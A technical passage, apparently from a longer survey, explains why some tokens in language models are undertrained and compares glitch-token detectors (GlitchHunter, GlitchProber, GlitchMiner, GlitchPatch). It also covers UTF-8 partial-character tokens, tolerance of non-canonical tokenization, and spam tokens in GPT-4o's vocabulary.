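With η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the exponent is −3, and about 5% of the original length remains. Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, which also weakens the decay. If the rate fell steadily to zero in this example, about 22% would remain.

Weight decay shortens the embedding row of a token that never appears in training, but the row keeps its random starting direction, which contains no information about the token's spelling or meaning. If a token appears once every 10,000 steps, its row loses about a quarter of its length between appearances at the full learning rate, but each appearance adds a correction that reflects the context. Frequent tokens therefore tend to have longer rows than rare ones.

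The output embedding of an unseen token does get a gradient, because the model scores every token in the vocabulary each time it makes a prediction. If *h* is the list of numbers that summarises the preceding text, and *p_i* is the probability the model gives to token *i*, the gradient of the loss for that token's output embedding is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} = (p_i - y_i)\,h$$

where *y_i* is 1 if token *i* really came next and 0 if it didn't. Training moves the row against its gradient. The row of the correct token moves towards *h*, and all the others move away from it, each in proportion to its probability. For an ordinary token, the two kinds of push gradually build up a picture of the contexts where it belongs. An unseen token only ever gets pushed away. Ignoring weight decay, its row after *T* steps is

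$$e_i(T) = e_i(0) - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_i(t)\,h(t)$$

The summaries *h* differ between positions, but their average is not zero. Over billions of predictions, the differences largely cancel out, leaving the effect of the average to accumulate. All unseen tokens have similarly low probabilities, so their rows get nearly the same series of pushes and end up pointing in roughly the same direction, away from the average *h*. The pushes weaken as the probabilities fall, but Adam, the most common training algorithm, scales up consistently small corrections, so the rows can still move far.

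Land and Bartolo suggest that the model uses this shared direction. If *h* has a constant component and the unseen tokens' rows point against it, those tokens all get very low scores in every context. The model can then rule out thousands of useless tokens without learning anything about each one.

Repeating an unseen token is therefore hard for two reasons. The input embedding doesn't indicate which string the user typed, and the output embedding would give the correct token a very low score even if the rest of the model had identified it.

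Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, have tied embeddings, meaning they use one table for both input and output. In these models, gradients from the output side update every row at every training step, even the rows of tokens that never appear in the input. An unseen token's row therefore does not just shrink towards zero, so its length is a poor clue that the token is unseen, though its direction is still informative.

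### Why closeness to the centre was an unreliable clue

Rumbelow and Watkins had found their strange tokens near the centre of the vocabulary, the average of all its embeddings. In the measurements for *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, that pattern held in only two of three models:

| Model | Embeddings | Average token's distance from the centre | Strange tokens' distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Separate | 1.00 | about 0.06 |
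| GPT-2 small | Tied | 3.39 | about 1.53 |
| GPT-2 XL | Tied | 1.84 | about 3.33 |

GPT-J keeps its input embeddings separate from its output embeddings, so the input embedding of an unseen token stays near zero. The average of the input embeddings is also near zero because they point in different directions, so an unseen token's embedding lies close to the average.

In the GPT-2 models, the unseen tokens should have drifted together in a common direction. The distances fit this, varying by less than 1% among the twenty or so strange tokens listed for each model. But the theory doesn't predict whether these tokens end up close to the centre compared with other tokens. In GPT-2 small, ordinary tokens are spread so widely that the strange tokens are relatively close to the centre, at a distance of 1.53. In GPT-2 XL, ordinary tokens are packed more tightly, with common words such as *It* and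 *That* nearest the centre, and the strange tokens are on the outside.

Nobody has explained why the two GPT-2 models differ. Rumbelow and Watkins thought different starting values might be responsible and wanted to examine saved copies of the models from earlier in training. For detection, it is better to compare a suspicious token with tokens known to be untrained than with the centre.

### Finding undertrained tokens from the weights

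Land and Bartolo turned this idea into a three-stage method that checks the tokenizer, ranks the tokens by their embeddings, and prompts the model with the most suspicious ones.

The tokenizer check sets aside entries that would interfere with the later stages. Some are partial-character tokens, which cannot be put into a prompt as text. Others are unreachable tokens, such as the spare token many vocabularies have for the byte that encodes the letter *a*, which already has its own token. Land and Bartolo also list special tokens separately, such as start-of-text markers, and recognise them by their angle or square brackets.

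This check can also reveal software faults. In OLMo, it flagged more than 200 combinations of spaces and line breaks as unreachable, although the model had clearly been trained on many of them. This was partly because an update to the tokenizer software had changed how it split such text, so the model no longer received those tokens.

For the ranking, Land and Bartolo use different indicators for tied and separate embeddings. With tied embeddings, they choose a set *R* of tokens that are almost certainly untrained and average their output embeddings:

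$$u = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} e_r$$

They then compute the cosine distance between this average and each token's output embedding:

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot u}{\|e_i\|\,\|u\|}$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Tokens with the smallest distances are the most suspicious. The set *R* can include the byte values that never occur in UTF-8, placeholder tokens that developers reserved for later use, or surplus rows at the end of the table. GPT-J, for instance, has 50,400 rows for 50,257 tokens, because the rounder number was more convenient. Choosing *R* requires care. Land and Bartolo found that models had often seen special tokens that should have been untrained, probably because guides and program code about language models mention them as ordinary text.

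With separate embeddings, the indicator is simply the length of the input embedding:

$$L_i = \|e_i^{\text{in}}\| = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(e_{i,k}^{\text{in}}\right)^2}$$

Short rows are suspicious, and no reference tokens are necessary.

In some models, especially the Gemma family, all the embeddings point in similar directions, which could blur the differences in cosine distance. Land and Bartolo tried subtracting the average embedding first, or removing the main direction in which the embeddings vary, but neither helped consistently. For Gemma 2B, they confirmed 3,161 tokens with neither adjustment, 3,310 after subtracting the average, and 2,889 after removing the main direction. For Cohere's Command R, the three counts were almost the same.

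The last stage tests the top 2% of the ranking with three prompts, because a suspicious embedding doesn't prove that the model mishandles the token. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly, then gives 19 examples that all use the candidate token. Another gives an example in which the answer begins by quoting a nonsense word, then asks what the candidate token means. The third repeats the token over and over after a line stating that it will repeat indefinitely.

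For each prompt, the model generates three tokens, and Land and Bartolo record the probability it gives the candidate at each position. They confirm the candidate as undertrained only if the highest of all these probabilities is below 1%. This standard is strict because a model would normally give the next token in such repetitive text a probability close to 100%.

### How well the indicators work

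OLMo v1.7's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare the indicators with the number of times each token had appeared in it. The two were closely related across the whole range of frequencies, which spans ten orders of magnitude.

They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens and found 191 with a probability below 1%. The shortlist of 993 tokens contained 175 of these, or 92%, so checking 2% of the vocabulary found nearly everything that a full search would have found. Only 16 of the remaining 48,582 tokens failed. (Land and Bartolo's overview of all models gives 178 for OLMo. Depending on the indicator, the count ranges from 175 to 179.)

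In most of the models tested, between 5% and 50% of the shortlisted tokens failed, or about 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The exceptions included GPT-NeoX, with only ten confirmed tokens (0.02%), and Qwen1.5 32B, with 2,450 (1.6%). The Qwen figure is probably too low, because 83% of that model's shortlist failed and there must be more such tokens just below the cut-off.

The length of a token's input embedding helps identify rarely seen tokens only under some training settings. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply weight decay only to the embedding rows used in each step, so the rows of unseen tokens never shrink. Those rows are still shorter than most, and length works reasonably well as an indicator. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, and Land and Bartolo had to rely on its output embeddings instead. Developers often don't document these settings.

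The prompts can also give misleading results. A model may learn a token only as input, such as the marker for the start of a text, and never learn to output it. In AI21's Jamba model, that marker had a probability of about one in 100 million, although the embeddings show that it was included in training. A model strongly biased toward English may translate a foreign word instead of copying it. A model may also leave out the space at the start of a token, so Land and Bartolo vary the spacing and quotation marks in their prompts to make this less likely.

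Failures can also go undetected because the prompts make copying very easy. A model that repeats a token after 19 examples may still misread it in an ordinary question. All the models in the study used BPE, so the results may not apply to Unigram, the main alternative, which doesn't leave merge fragments.

The weights of closed models are secret, so their embeddings can't be examined, but candidate tokens found in other ways can still be tested. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and several open models use the same vocabulary as GPT-4, so Land and Bartolo tested OpenAI's models on tokens that had failed in those open models. For Claude 2, they searched its published tokenizer for long tokens contained in even longer ones. They put the candidates into a Python list of "passwords" and asked each chatbot to print every item unchanged on its own line, which they found produced fewer false alarms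 than other kinds of prompt. All OpenAI models older than GPT-4o got many of the strings wrong. Claude 2.1 failed on some of its candidates, but the Claude 3 models, which seem to have a different tokenizer, copied them correctly.

### Searching for clusters

Other researchers have looked for tokens that cause errors whether or not they are undertrained. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* introduced GlitchHunter, which relies on the observation that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings. This is expected for undertrained tokens, since short input embeddings are all close to zero and therefore to each other.

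GlitchHunter first links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer tokens. It then divides the tokens into clusters using the Leiden algorithm, a standard way of finding tightly connected groups in a network. GlitchHunter tests a random 5% of each cluster by asking the model to repeat the tokens, and discards the clusters in which too few tokens fail. It builds a new network from the remaining tokens and repeats the process until a round removes nothing.

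The researchers tested GlitchHunter on eight open models: two versions each of GPT-2, Llama 2 and ChatGLM, plus Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. They compared its output with that of a full search, which used the study's three tasks (repetition, spelling and counting characters). On average, 99.4% of the tokens GlitchHunter reported were glitch tokens (its precision), and it found 63.2% of all glitch tokens (its recall). It took between 41 and 124 minutes per model, while a full search took about four to eleven hours. Choosing the cluster nearest to the centre of the vocabulary, a method similar to Rumbelow and Watkins's original clue, gave a precision of 30% and a recall of 24%.

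GlitchHunter's near-perfect precision is hard to explain from the description of the method. It keeps whole clusters after testing a small sample, and the researchers set the required share of failures to zero, so some normal tokens should have remained unless a final check removed them. The results also imply exactly 349 glitch tokens in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, so the researchers probably used one list for both models, even though the two differ greatly in how well they copy strange tokens.

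### Searching the model's internal activity

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens to glitch tokens inside a model, after the embedding stage. A transformer processes text in a series of layers. Each has an attention part, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. In Llama 2, patterns of activity were similar across normal tokens but scattered across glitch tokens. The differences were greatest in layers 19 to 31 (of 32, counting from zero), so an initially small anomaly seems to grow as it passes through the model.

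Their detector, also called GlitchProber, first asks the model to repeat a random 10% of its vocabulary and labels each of these tokens as normal or glitchy based on the result. It records the attention and MLP activity for each token in selected layers (19 to 28 in Llama 2) and condenses these thousands of numbers to 75. A simple classifier, a support vector machine, learns to distinguish the two groups, then sorts the rest of the vocabulary. Finally, GlitchProber asks the model to repeat every token the classifier flagged and drops the ones the model repeats correctly.

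The final check guarantees a precision of 100%, because the test that removes false alarms is the same one that defines a glitch token. Recall is more informative, and it averaged 64.5% on five models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78. The paper's abstract gives 0.86, which matches a separate experiment rather than the main comparison. Without the final check, the F1 score fell by about 0.32.

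GlitchProber took 89 minutes per model on average, compared with almost 27 hours for a full search. Most of the time saved comes from running the model once per token instead of having it write a whole answer. Using a larger sample helped surprisingly little. With 70% of Llama 2's vocabulary in the sample, recall was 78%, only slightly more than the roughly 70% that directly testing that many tokens should find without any classifier.

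Zhang and colleagues also tested GlitchHunter and measured an average recall of 26.5%, compared with 63.2% in the original study. On Llama 2 7B, which both teams tested, GlitchHunter found more glitch tokens in the new test, 1,955 instead of about 1,494. Its recall still fell from 65% to 30%, because Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425 glitch tokens in the model and the original study had counted about 2,300. Recall figures from different studies therefore can't show which detector is better.

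### Searching for uncertainty

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make a model uncertain. Their prompt asks the model to repeat a token and already contains the beginning of the answer, up to the opening quotation mark. The next token should then be the one in question. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the model's prediction:

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

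Here *p(v)* is the probability the model assigns to *v* as the next token after a prompt containing token *t*. The entropy is zero if the model puts all the probability on one token and high if it spreads the probability over many.

Computing this for the whole vocabulary would be slow, so GlitchMiner moves through it in small steps. It starts from the token with the shortest embedding and finds its 32 nearest neighbours. To estimate their entropies, it uses the gradient, which shows how the entropy changes when the starting token's embedding *e_c* moves slightly:

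$$\hat H(t) \approx H(c) + \nabla H(c)\cdot(e_t - e_c)$$

It then tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest true entropy. The estimate is accurate only for nearby tokens, and considering more neighbours at a time generally made the search worse. A candidate counts as a glitch token if the model's top choice is wrong on all three of Wu and colleagues' checking prompts.

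They compared three methods on ten models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi-3 and Mistral families, counting the glitch tokens among the first 2,000 candidates from each method:

| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo's indicators | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 983 | 1,089 |
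| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Average of all ten models | 83 | 886 | 980 |

GlitchMiner's average lead over Land and Bartolo is about 11%, which is modest given that their method, ranking tokens by their embeddings, is much simpler. With 1,000 candidates, the simpler method did better on Llama 3.1. On Qwen2.5, more than 90% of the candidates from either method failed, so 2,000 candidates were too few to show which was better. GlitchHunter's very low counts may be partly due to the test format, since GlitchHunter was built to select clusters, not to rank individual tokens.

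Searching by entropy can also miss a token that the model always reads as the same wrong word, as ChatGPT did when it read SolidGoldMagikarp as "distribute". The model gives that wrong word a high probability, so entropy is low, and GlitchMiner would find the token only if it happened to be among the neighbours selected for testing.

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents GlitchQuiz, the newest detector, which works without looking inside the model. Inspired by the way people learn a language, it has the model repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, using more varied prompts than earlier studies. Tang and colleagues report that it surpasses existing detection methods. Some advantage in coverage comes from the tasks themselves, since spelling and counting will flag tokens that pass a repetition test.

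### Why estimates range from 0.1% to 20%

Several of the same researchers used the GlitchQuiz tasks for *GlitchPatch*, which tested every entry in the vocabularies of ten models. Between 11.9% of tokens (Qwen3.8 27B) and 19.5% (Mistral 7B) failed at least one task. Land and Bartolo's typical range is 0.1% to 1%. Newer models have not suddenly become far worse. The results for two Llama vocabularies show how much the count depends on the test:

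| Test | Tokens searched | Llama 2 7B (32,000 tokens) | Llama 3 or 3.1 8B (128,256 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo: probability below 1% with all three prompts | Top 2% of the ranking | 20 (0.06%) | 556 (0.4%) |
| Wu and colleagues: wrong top choice with all three prompts | First 2,000 candidates | 532 (1.7%) | 1,164 (0.9%) |
| *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*: failure in repetition, spelling or counting | All | about 2,300 (7%) | not tested |
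| Zhang and colleagues: failure with one repetition prompt | All | 6,425 (20%) | not tested |
| *GlitchPatch*: failure in repetition | All | not tested | 11,733 (9%) |
| *GlitchPatch*: failure in repetition, spelling or counting | All | not tested | 22,026 (17%) |

The first two rows are minimum counts because the searches stopped early, but the wording of the prompt matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues tested only repetition, yet they counted almost three times as many glitch tokens in Llama 2 as the study with three tasks. Their prompt was a plain request to repeat the token, whereas the earlier study gave the model several worked examples and began the answer for it. A chat model can easily fail a plain request by adding a comment or completing a word fragment.

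*GlitchPatch* also includes partial-character tokens, which Land and Bartolo leave out, as do Wu and colleagues. Its repetition task requires the output to match the token byte for byte. Failures in this task alone affect 6.8% to 9.6% of each vocabulary, so spelling and counting account for a little under half of the total. Averaged over the ten models, about 22% of the flagged tokens fail only the counting task.

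A model that reads whole tokens can miscount the letters of a word it has seen millions of times. Such an error shows that the model doesn't know the token's exact spelling, but it isn't evidence of missing training data.

Llama 3.1 comes in two sizes with the same vocabulary, which helps to separate the tokens' faults from the models' abilities. The smaller model has 8 billion parameters and the larger 70 billion:

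| Task failed | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 | 10,049 | −14% |
| Spelling, but not repetition | 4,846 | 3,439 | −29% |
| Counting only | 5,447 | 2,390 | −56% |
| Total | 22,026 | 15,878 | −28% |

The total number of glitch tokens partly measures a model's ability. The larger model has 6,148 fewer than the smaller one, but the totals should be about the same if they depended only on how often each token occurred in training, assuming that Meta trained both models on similar text. Half of the difference comes from tokens where the smaller model fails only at counting. Repetition depends less on model size, so it is the better test for undertrained tokens.

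*GlitchPatch* defends the counting task because at least 80% to 88% of each vocabulary passes it. It argues that a general inability to count would affect nearly every token, so the failures must be specific to certain tokens. That is true, but a token can be difficult for reasons other than poor training. A model that counts three letters correctly may fail with fifteen, and long tokens would then fail however common they were. Comparing tokens of the same length but different frequency would show whether the failures come from length or from poor training.

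Even the strictest test's results may depend somewhat on model size. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 undertrained tokens in Gemma 2B but only 800 in Gemma 7B, and 306 in Command R but 75 in the larger Command R+. These models may also have trained on different amounts of text. But the larger version had slightly more undertrained tokens in both GPT-2 (67 versus 49) and Llama 2 (32 versus 20).

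## Tokens that hold only part of a character

A partial-character token contains only some of the bytes of a UTF-8 character, so it makes sense only next to a token that supplies the rest. These tokens can cause errors even if a model saw them often in training, and they allow a model to produce bytes that are not valid text.

### How a tokenizer splits a character

Byte-level BPE ignores where characters begin and end. The Japanese letter ミ (*mi*) has the bytes E3 83 9F, and its first two bytes also begin 63 other characters, nearly all in katakana, the Japanese script for foreign words. The pair E3 83 is therefore much more frequent than any one of these letters, and BPE merges it early. Later merges can join these two bytes, which are only part of a character, to whole characters.

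Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, give the example サーミ能, a meaningless string that a tokenizer splits in the middle of ミ:

| Token | Bytes | Displayed alone |
|---|---|---|
| サー and the start of ミ | E3 82 B5 E3 83 BC E3 83 | サー� |
| the end of ミ and 能 | 9F E8 83 BD | �能 |

Both tokens probably come from ordinary words. In the Japanese for "service" (サービス) and "server" (サーバー), サー is followed by a letter whose first two bytes are E3 83. In 機能 ("function"), the character before 能 ends in the byte 9F. More than 2,000 other characters also end in 9F, so a model needs the preceding token to determine which character the byte completes.

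Jang and colleagues counted between 1,222 and 2,956 partial-character tokens in each of five models, about 1% of the vocabulary. Some are left over from the merges that build the vocabulary, and others come from faulty text. Land and Bartolo traced several in Cohere's Command R to a program that converted flag images on Wikipedia pages into emoji and added invisible characters after the English flag.

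Only some tokenizers allow such mixtures. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes byte-level tokenizers, where a token can be any string of bytes, from byte-fallback tokenizers, where every token contains whole characters except for the single-byte tokens that spell out characters missing from the vocabulary. OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Qwen, Llama 3 and OLMo are byte-level. Llama 2 and the first three generations of Gemma use byte fallback. Gemma 3, for example, needs three single-byte tokens for ꙮ, a letter known from one 15th-century manuscript.

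### Output that is not valid text

Firestone and colleagues prove that if a vocabulary contains even one token that is not valid UTF-8, a model using it can produce invalid output, because a model that is free to choose any token can choose that one and stop. The proof also covers byte-fallback tokenizers, since a single byte from a multi-byte character is invalid on its own. Developers could avoid the problem by using only whole characters, but a vocabulary without a token for every Unicode character would then be unable to represent some text. A workshop version, *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8*, presents the choice between these two faults as inevitable.

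The theorem shows that a vocabulary permits invalid UTF-8, but not how often a trained model produces it. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) studied how a model learns to avoid invalid UTF-8 by training one with 355 million parameters on 80 billion tokens of Japanese, Korean, Chinese and English. Its vocabulary had only 8,000 tokens, so it had to write many characters byte by byte. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error based on the loss, levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens, while the share of valid UTF-8 levelled off after 4.2 billion.

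In one test, the finished model received only the first two bytes of a character. Its validity score, which gives partial credit for unfinished characters, was 96.2% for common characters, 95.3% for rare ones and 87.0% for characters that never appeared in training. The unseen characters were all four bytes long and the others three, so the unfamiliar length may partly explain the lower score. Scores without partial credit were much lower. With a sentence as context, the model completed the correct character in 60.3% of cases. Larger models trained on more text should do better, but neither study measures how often they produce invalid bytes.

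Developers can block invalid sequences with a mask, a filter that excludes any token that cannot validly come next. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes a mask for a 27-billion-parameter model converted to write single bytes. Without the mask, the model occasionally produced invalid sequences. It also produced valid but wrong characters, such as a currency symbol in place of a superscript that starts with the same byte. A mask cannot prevent this second kind of error, and it cannot complete a character if the answer reaches its length limit partway through.

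The mask also had a bug that turned almost all Chinese output into replacement characters when combined with a setting that overlaps processing steps to save time. The developers initially thought the model had not learned to encode Chinese, and they had to re-examine every score they had obtained with the mask on.

### Broken characters in software

Software can damage a correct answer by converting its tokens to text one at a time. The logical symbol ∀ ("for all") has the bytes E2 88 80, which a tokenizer may split into E2 88 and 80. Decoded together, they give ∀, but decoded separately, they give two replacement characters. In general, for two token sequences *a* and *b*, it is possible that

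$$\text{decode}(a)\,\text{decode}(b) \neq \text{decode}(ab)$$

Chatbots usually stream their answers, displaying each piece of text as the model generates it. Firestone and colleagues trace a common streaming fault to decoding each token separately. After a user reported missing and garbled characters in Hugging Face's server software, developers fixed the same problem in vLLM, SGLang and OpenLLM, three other programs for running models. The usual fix is to keep the recent tokens, decode them together, and hold back the new text while it ends in a replacement character.

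This works within a single answer, but not if a program decodes two parts separately and then joins them. Firestone and colleagues show this with the opening of the *Rigveda*, a Sanskrit text, which takes twelve tokens in GPT-4's tokenizer. Decoding the first five separately from the other seven destroys a letter. Deleting the invalid bytes does not help, because it leaves a different string that looks normal. The Unicode standard warns against silent deletion for this reason, especially in text that contains program code.

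Tests in English usually don't reveal these faults because ASCII characters are one byte long. Tests in another script may not reveal them either. For example, Qwen3's tokenizer did not split any characters in Firestone and colleagues' sample of Serbian Cyrillic.

Partial-character tokens can also crash programs that force a model's output to follow a grammar. One such program, SynCode, used to check output one character at a time, so it could not handle a token that held only part of a character. In a test that asked for a single emoji in response to each of 100 tweets, the old version crashed every time. A new version that checks bytes never crashed, and 62% of the answers were correct.

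Another fault occurs when a vocabulary lacks a byte it needs. StarCoder2 has no token for the byte F1, and Land and Bartolo found that its tokenizer replaces this byte with the end-of-text token, which normally separates unrelated documents. An F1 byte in the input can therefore insert a false document boundary.

*TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, explains that such gaps arise because the BPE training program it used includes only the bytes that occur in the tokenizer's training text. The byte F1 is easy to miss because in valid UTF-8 it only begins code points that Unicode has not yet assigned to characters, so ordinary text should rarely trigger the fault in StarCoder2. A tokenizer trained only on English could lack bytes that other languages need, and three of the English-only tokenizers in *TokEval* had incomplete sets of bytes.

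### Well-trained tokens that fail together

Jang and colleagues suspected that partial-character tokens depend so heavily on their usual neighbours that models would mishandle them in unfamiliar pairs. To test this, they matched tokens that end with an unfinished character to tokens that begin with the number of bytes needed to complete it. They kept a pair only if it formed valid text that the tokenizer would split back into the same two tokens. They also required the text to mix scripts, such as katakana and Chinese characters, because a model is unlikely to have seen such combinations in training.

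They ranked the tokens in each vocabulary using Land and Bartolo's embedding indicators and excluded the half that looked less well trained. This left up to 100 pairs per model. For comparison, they replaced both tokens in each pair with whole-character tokens of similar rank. A pair counted as a failure only if the model could not repeat it for any of four prompts, such as a direct request to repeat it or a question about its meaning.

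In a further control, they kept the text of the improbable pairs but tokenized it so that no token boundary fell inside a character. For サーミ能, they tokenized サー, ミ and 能 separately.

| Model | Whole-character pairs | Improbable pairs | Same text as improbable pairs, characters kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% failed | 48% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 20% | 77% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 33% | 12% |
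| Mistral Nemo | 1% | 73% | 1% |
| Command R | 8% | 49% | 55% |

The last column is the best evidence that the split characters cause the failures, because the text is the same and only the tokens differ. Four of the five models failed less often on the new token sequences, even though these should have been harder, since they are longer and the tokenizer would never produce them. Exaone still failed on half of the strings, so the strange text itself seems to be a large part of its problem.

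Command R was an exception, doing slightly worse when characters were kept whole, and Jang and colleagues could not explain why. In its test set, 81 of the 100 pairs combined Hebrew and Korean. When they tested 38 such pairs in Llama 3.1, keeping the characters whole reduced the failures from 32 to 20, so the combination of scripts doesn't explain Command R's result. Llama 3.1 did, however, fail on more than half of these pairs with either tokenization.

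Unlike undertrained tokens, the tokens in these pairs work well with their usual neighbours and fail only in a new combination, so a search that tests one token at a time will miss them. Llama 3.1 has 1,224 partial-character tokens but about 71,000 possible pairs, and Command R has about 1.5 million possible pairs. Jang and colleagues deliberately chose strings that people are unlikely to write, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

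### Tolerance of other tokenizations

Models also receive unfamiliar token sequences when a program splits ordinary text in a non-canonical way, but they usually handle these much better. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three instruction-tuned models the questions from 20 benchmarks, split either into random smaller tokens or into single characters. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) ran similar tests on six tasks in 27 languages.

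| Study | Model | Performance lost, random split | Performance lost, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| Zheng and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

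A different split can even improve a model's accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of ten-digit numbers in threes from the right instead of the left, Llama 3.1's accuracy at adding and subtracting them rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

This tolerance depends on post-training. Models with only pretraining answered prompts tokenized character by character with garbled words such as "haviin", although they could repeat individual words about as well as instruction-tuned models. Both kinds were close to chance at telling a real misspelling from a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both treat the input as misspelled. The pretrained model then imitates the apparent mistakes, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the user spells. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*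 (2026) proposes that models reassemble the characters into words internally.

Llama 3.1 8B lost about twice as much accuracy in the multilingual study as in the English one. The tasks differ, so language may not account for the whole gap, but Ghosh and Jyothi also found large differences between languages on the same questions. In one control, they used only splits with nearly the same number of tokens as the canonical one. Accuracy on science questions barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) or Chinese (86.9% to 86.7%), but fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic. Longer input therefore can't be the only cause. The average loss across languages in this control was less than three percentage points, though, and such splits probably also change fewer token boundaries.

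Ghosh and Jyothi report that languages with more tokens per word tend to be more sensitive to how their text is split. This pattern does not hold when the canonical tokenization is already close to single characters, as it is for Gujarati and several other languages in Qwen3. Such text has few alternative splits, and the model's accuracy changes little.

These results are compatible with those of Jang and colleagues, because the alternative splits keep characters whole. English letters are single bytes, so no tokenizer can divide them. With Ghosh and Jyothi's method, many Armenian sentences had only one valid tokenization in Qwen3, so the method evidently kept characters whole too. Dividing characters into bytes would have allowed many more tokenizations. The retokenized strings in Jang and colleagues' control are also non-canonical, and Llama 3.1 could repeat 95% of them.

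The tasks also differ, because a model can misread a word in a benchmark question and still work out the answer from the rest, but it has no such context to help it copy a meaningless string exactly. Good benchmark results with unusual tokenizations therefore don't guarantee that a model can reproduce a username or a database entry. They do support using retokenization as a repair, as *GlitchPatch* does.

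## What leftover tokens reveal about training data and model identity

AI companies rarely disclose what text they train on, but many publish their tokenizers, partly so that customers can check their bills. A long token in a published vocabulary suggests that its string was frequent in the tokenizer's training text. If the model can also explain the string, the string probably appeared in the model's own training text.

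### Chinese spam in OpenAI's vocabulary

In May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new vocabulary called o200k. Within days, researchers noticed that many of its long Chinese tokens were advertisements for pornography and gambling. More than 90 of the 100 longest came from spam websites, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024). These tokens include phrases meaning "Beijing race car betting" and "China welfare lottery every day".

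The Language Log post adds that such phrases make up 90% of the language used to train the model. The longest tokens don't support that figure, even for the text used to train the tokenizer. They are an unrepresentative sample, because spammers repeat long phrases word for word and most ordinary Chinese words are short. Chinese also has no spaces between words, so BPE can merge an entire slogan into one token, which it can't do in English. Thai doesn't separate words with spaces either, and the same vocabulary has a token for the Thai phrase "today's football analysis".

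Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, made a fuller count of polluted tokens in o200k. They define a polluted token as one whose content is undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese, and consider only tokens of three or more Chinese characters. Twelve native speakers labelled the tokens and looked up unclear ones on Google. For example, 青青草 means "green grass" but is also the name of a pornographic app. Of the 773 polluted tokens they found, 459 were about gambling and 219 were adult content.

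For other vocabularies, a detector sorts each token into a category based on the token itself and its top ten Google results. The detector is GLM-4-32B, a Chinese language model, fine-tuned on the labelled tokens.

| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, also used by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 773 | 46.6% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.8% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | 48 | 1.0% |
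| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |

The low counts of polluted tokens for GLM-4 and Gemma are probably still too high. GLM-4's 19 include the names of the video game *League of Legends* and the streaming service iQiYi, as well as a step from a recipe. Gemma's only polluted token is 的游戏, an ordinary fragment containing the word for "game". GPT-4's count of zero is not good evidence of clean data, because its vocabulary has few long Chinese tokens of any kind. Llama 3's vocabulary, which builds on GPT-4's, has only about 100 long Chinese tokens.

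GPT-4o correctly repeated 54% of the polluted tokens and correctly explained 44%, compared with 96% and 88% of normal Chinese tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, which uses GPT-4's vocabulary and splits these phrases into shorter tokens, repeated all of them correctly. But it also explained fewer of the spam phrases correctly (72%, compared with 86% of normal ones), so obscure wording probably accounts for part of GPT-4o's difficulty.

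Zhang and colleagues suggest that the phrases appeared in GPT-4o's pretraining data but not in its post-training data. One Chinese news page in the mC4 corpus contains a single gambling phrase 67 times, among other spam at the top and bottom. Training on such pages would explain why GPT models often respond to one spam phrase with another. But exposure only in pretraining doesn't fully explain why the models can't repeat the phrases, since models can learn to copy a token from pretraining alone. OpenAI may have removed more of the spam from the model's training text than from the tokenizer's training text.

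### Estimating the amount of spam

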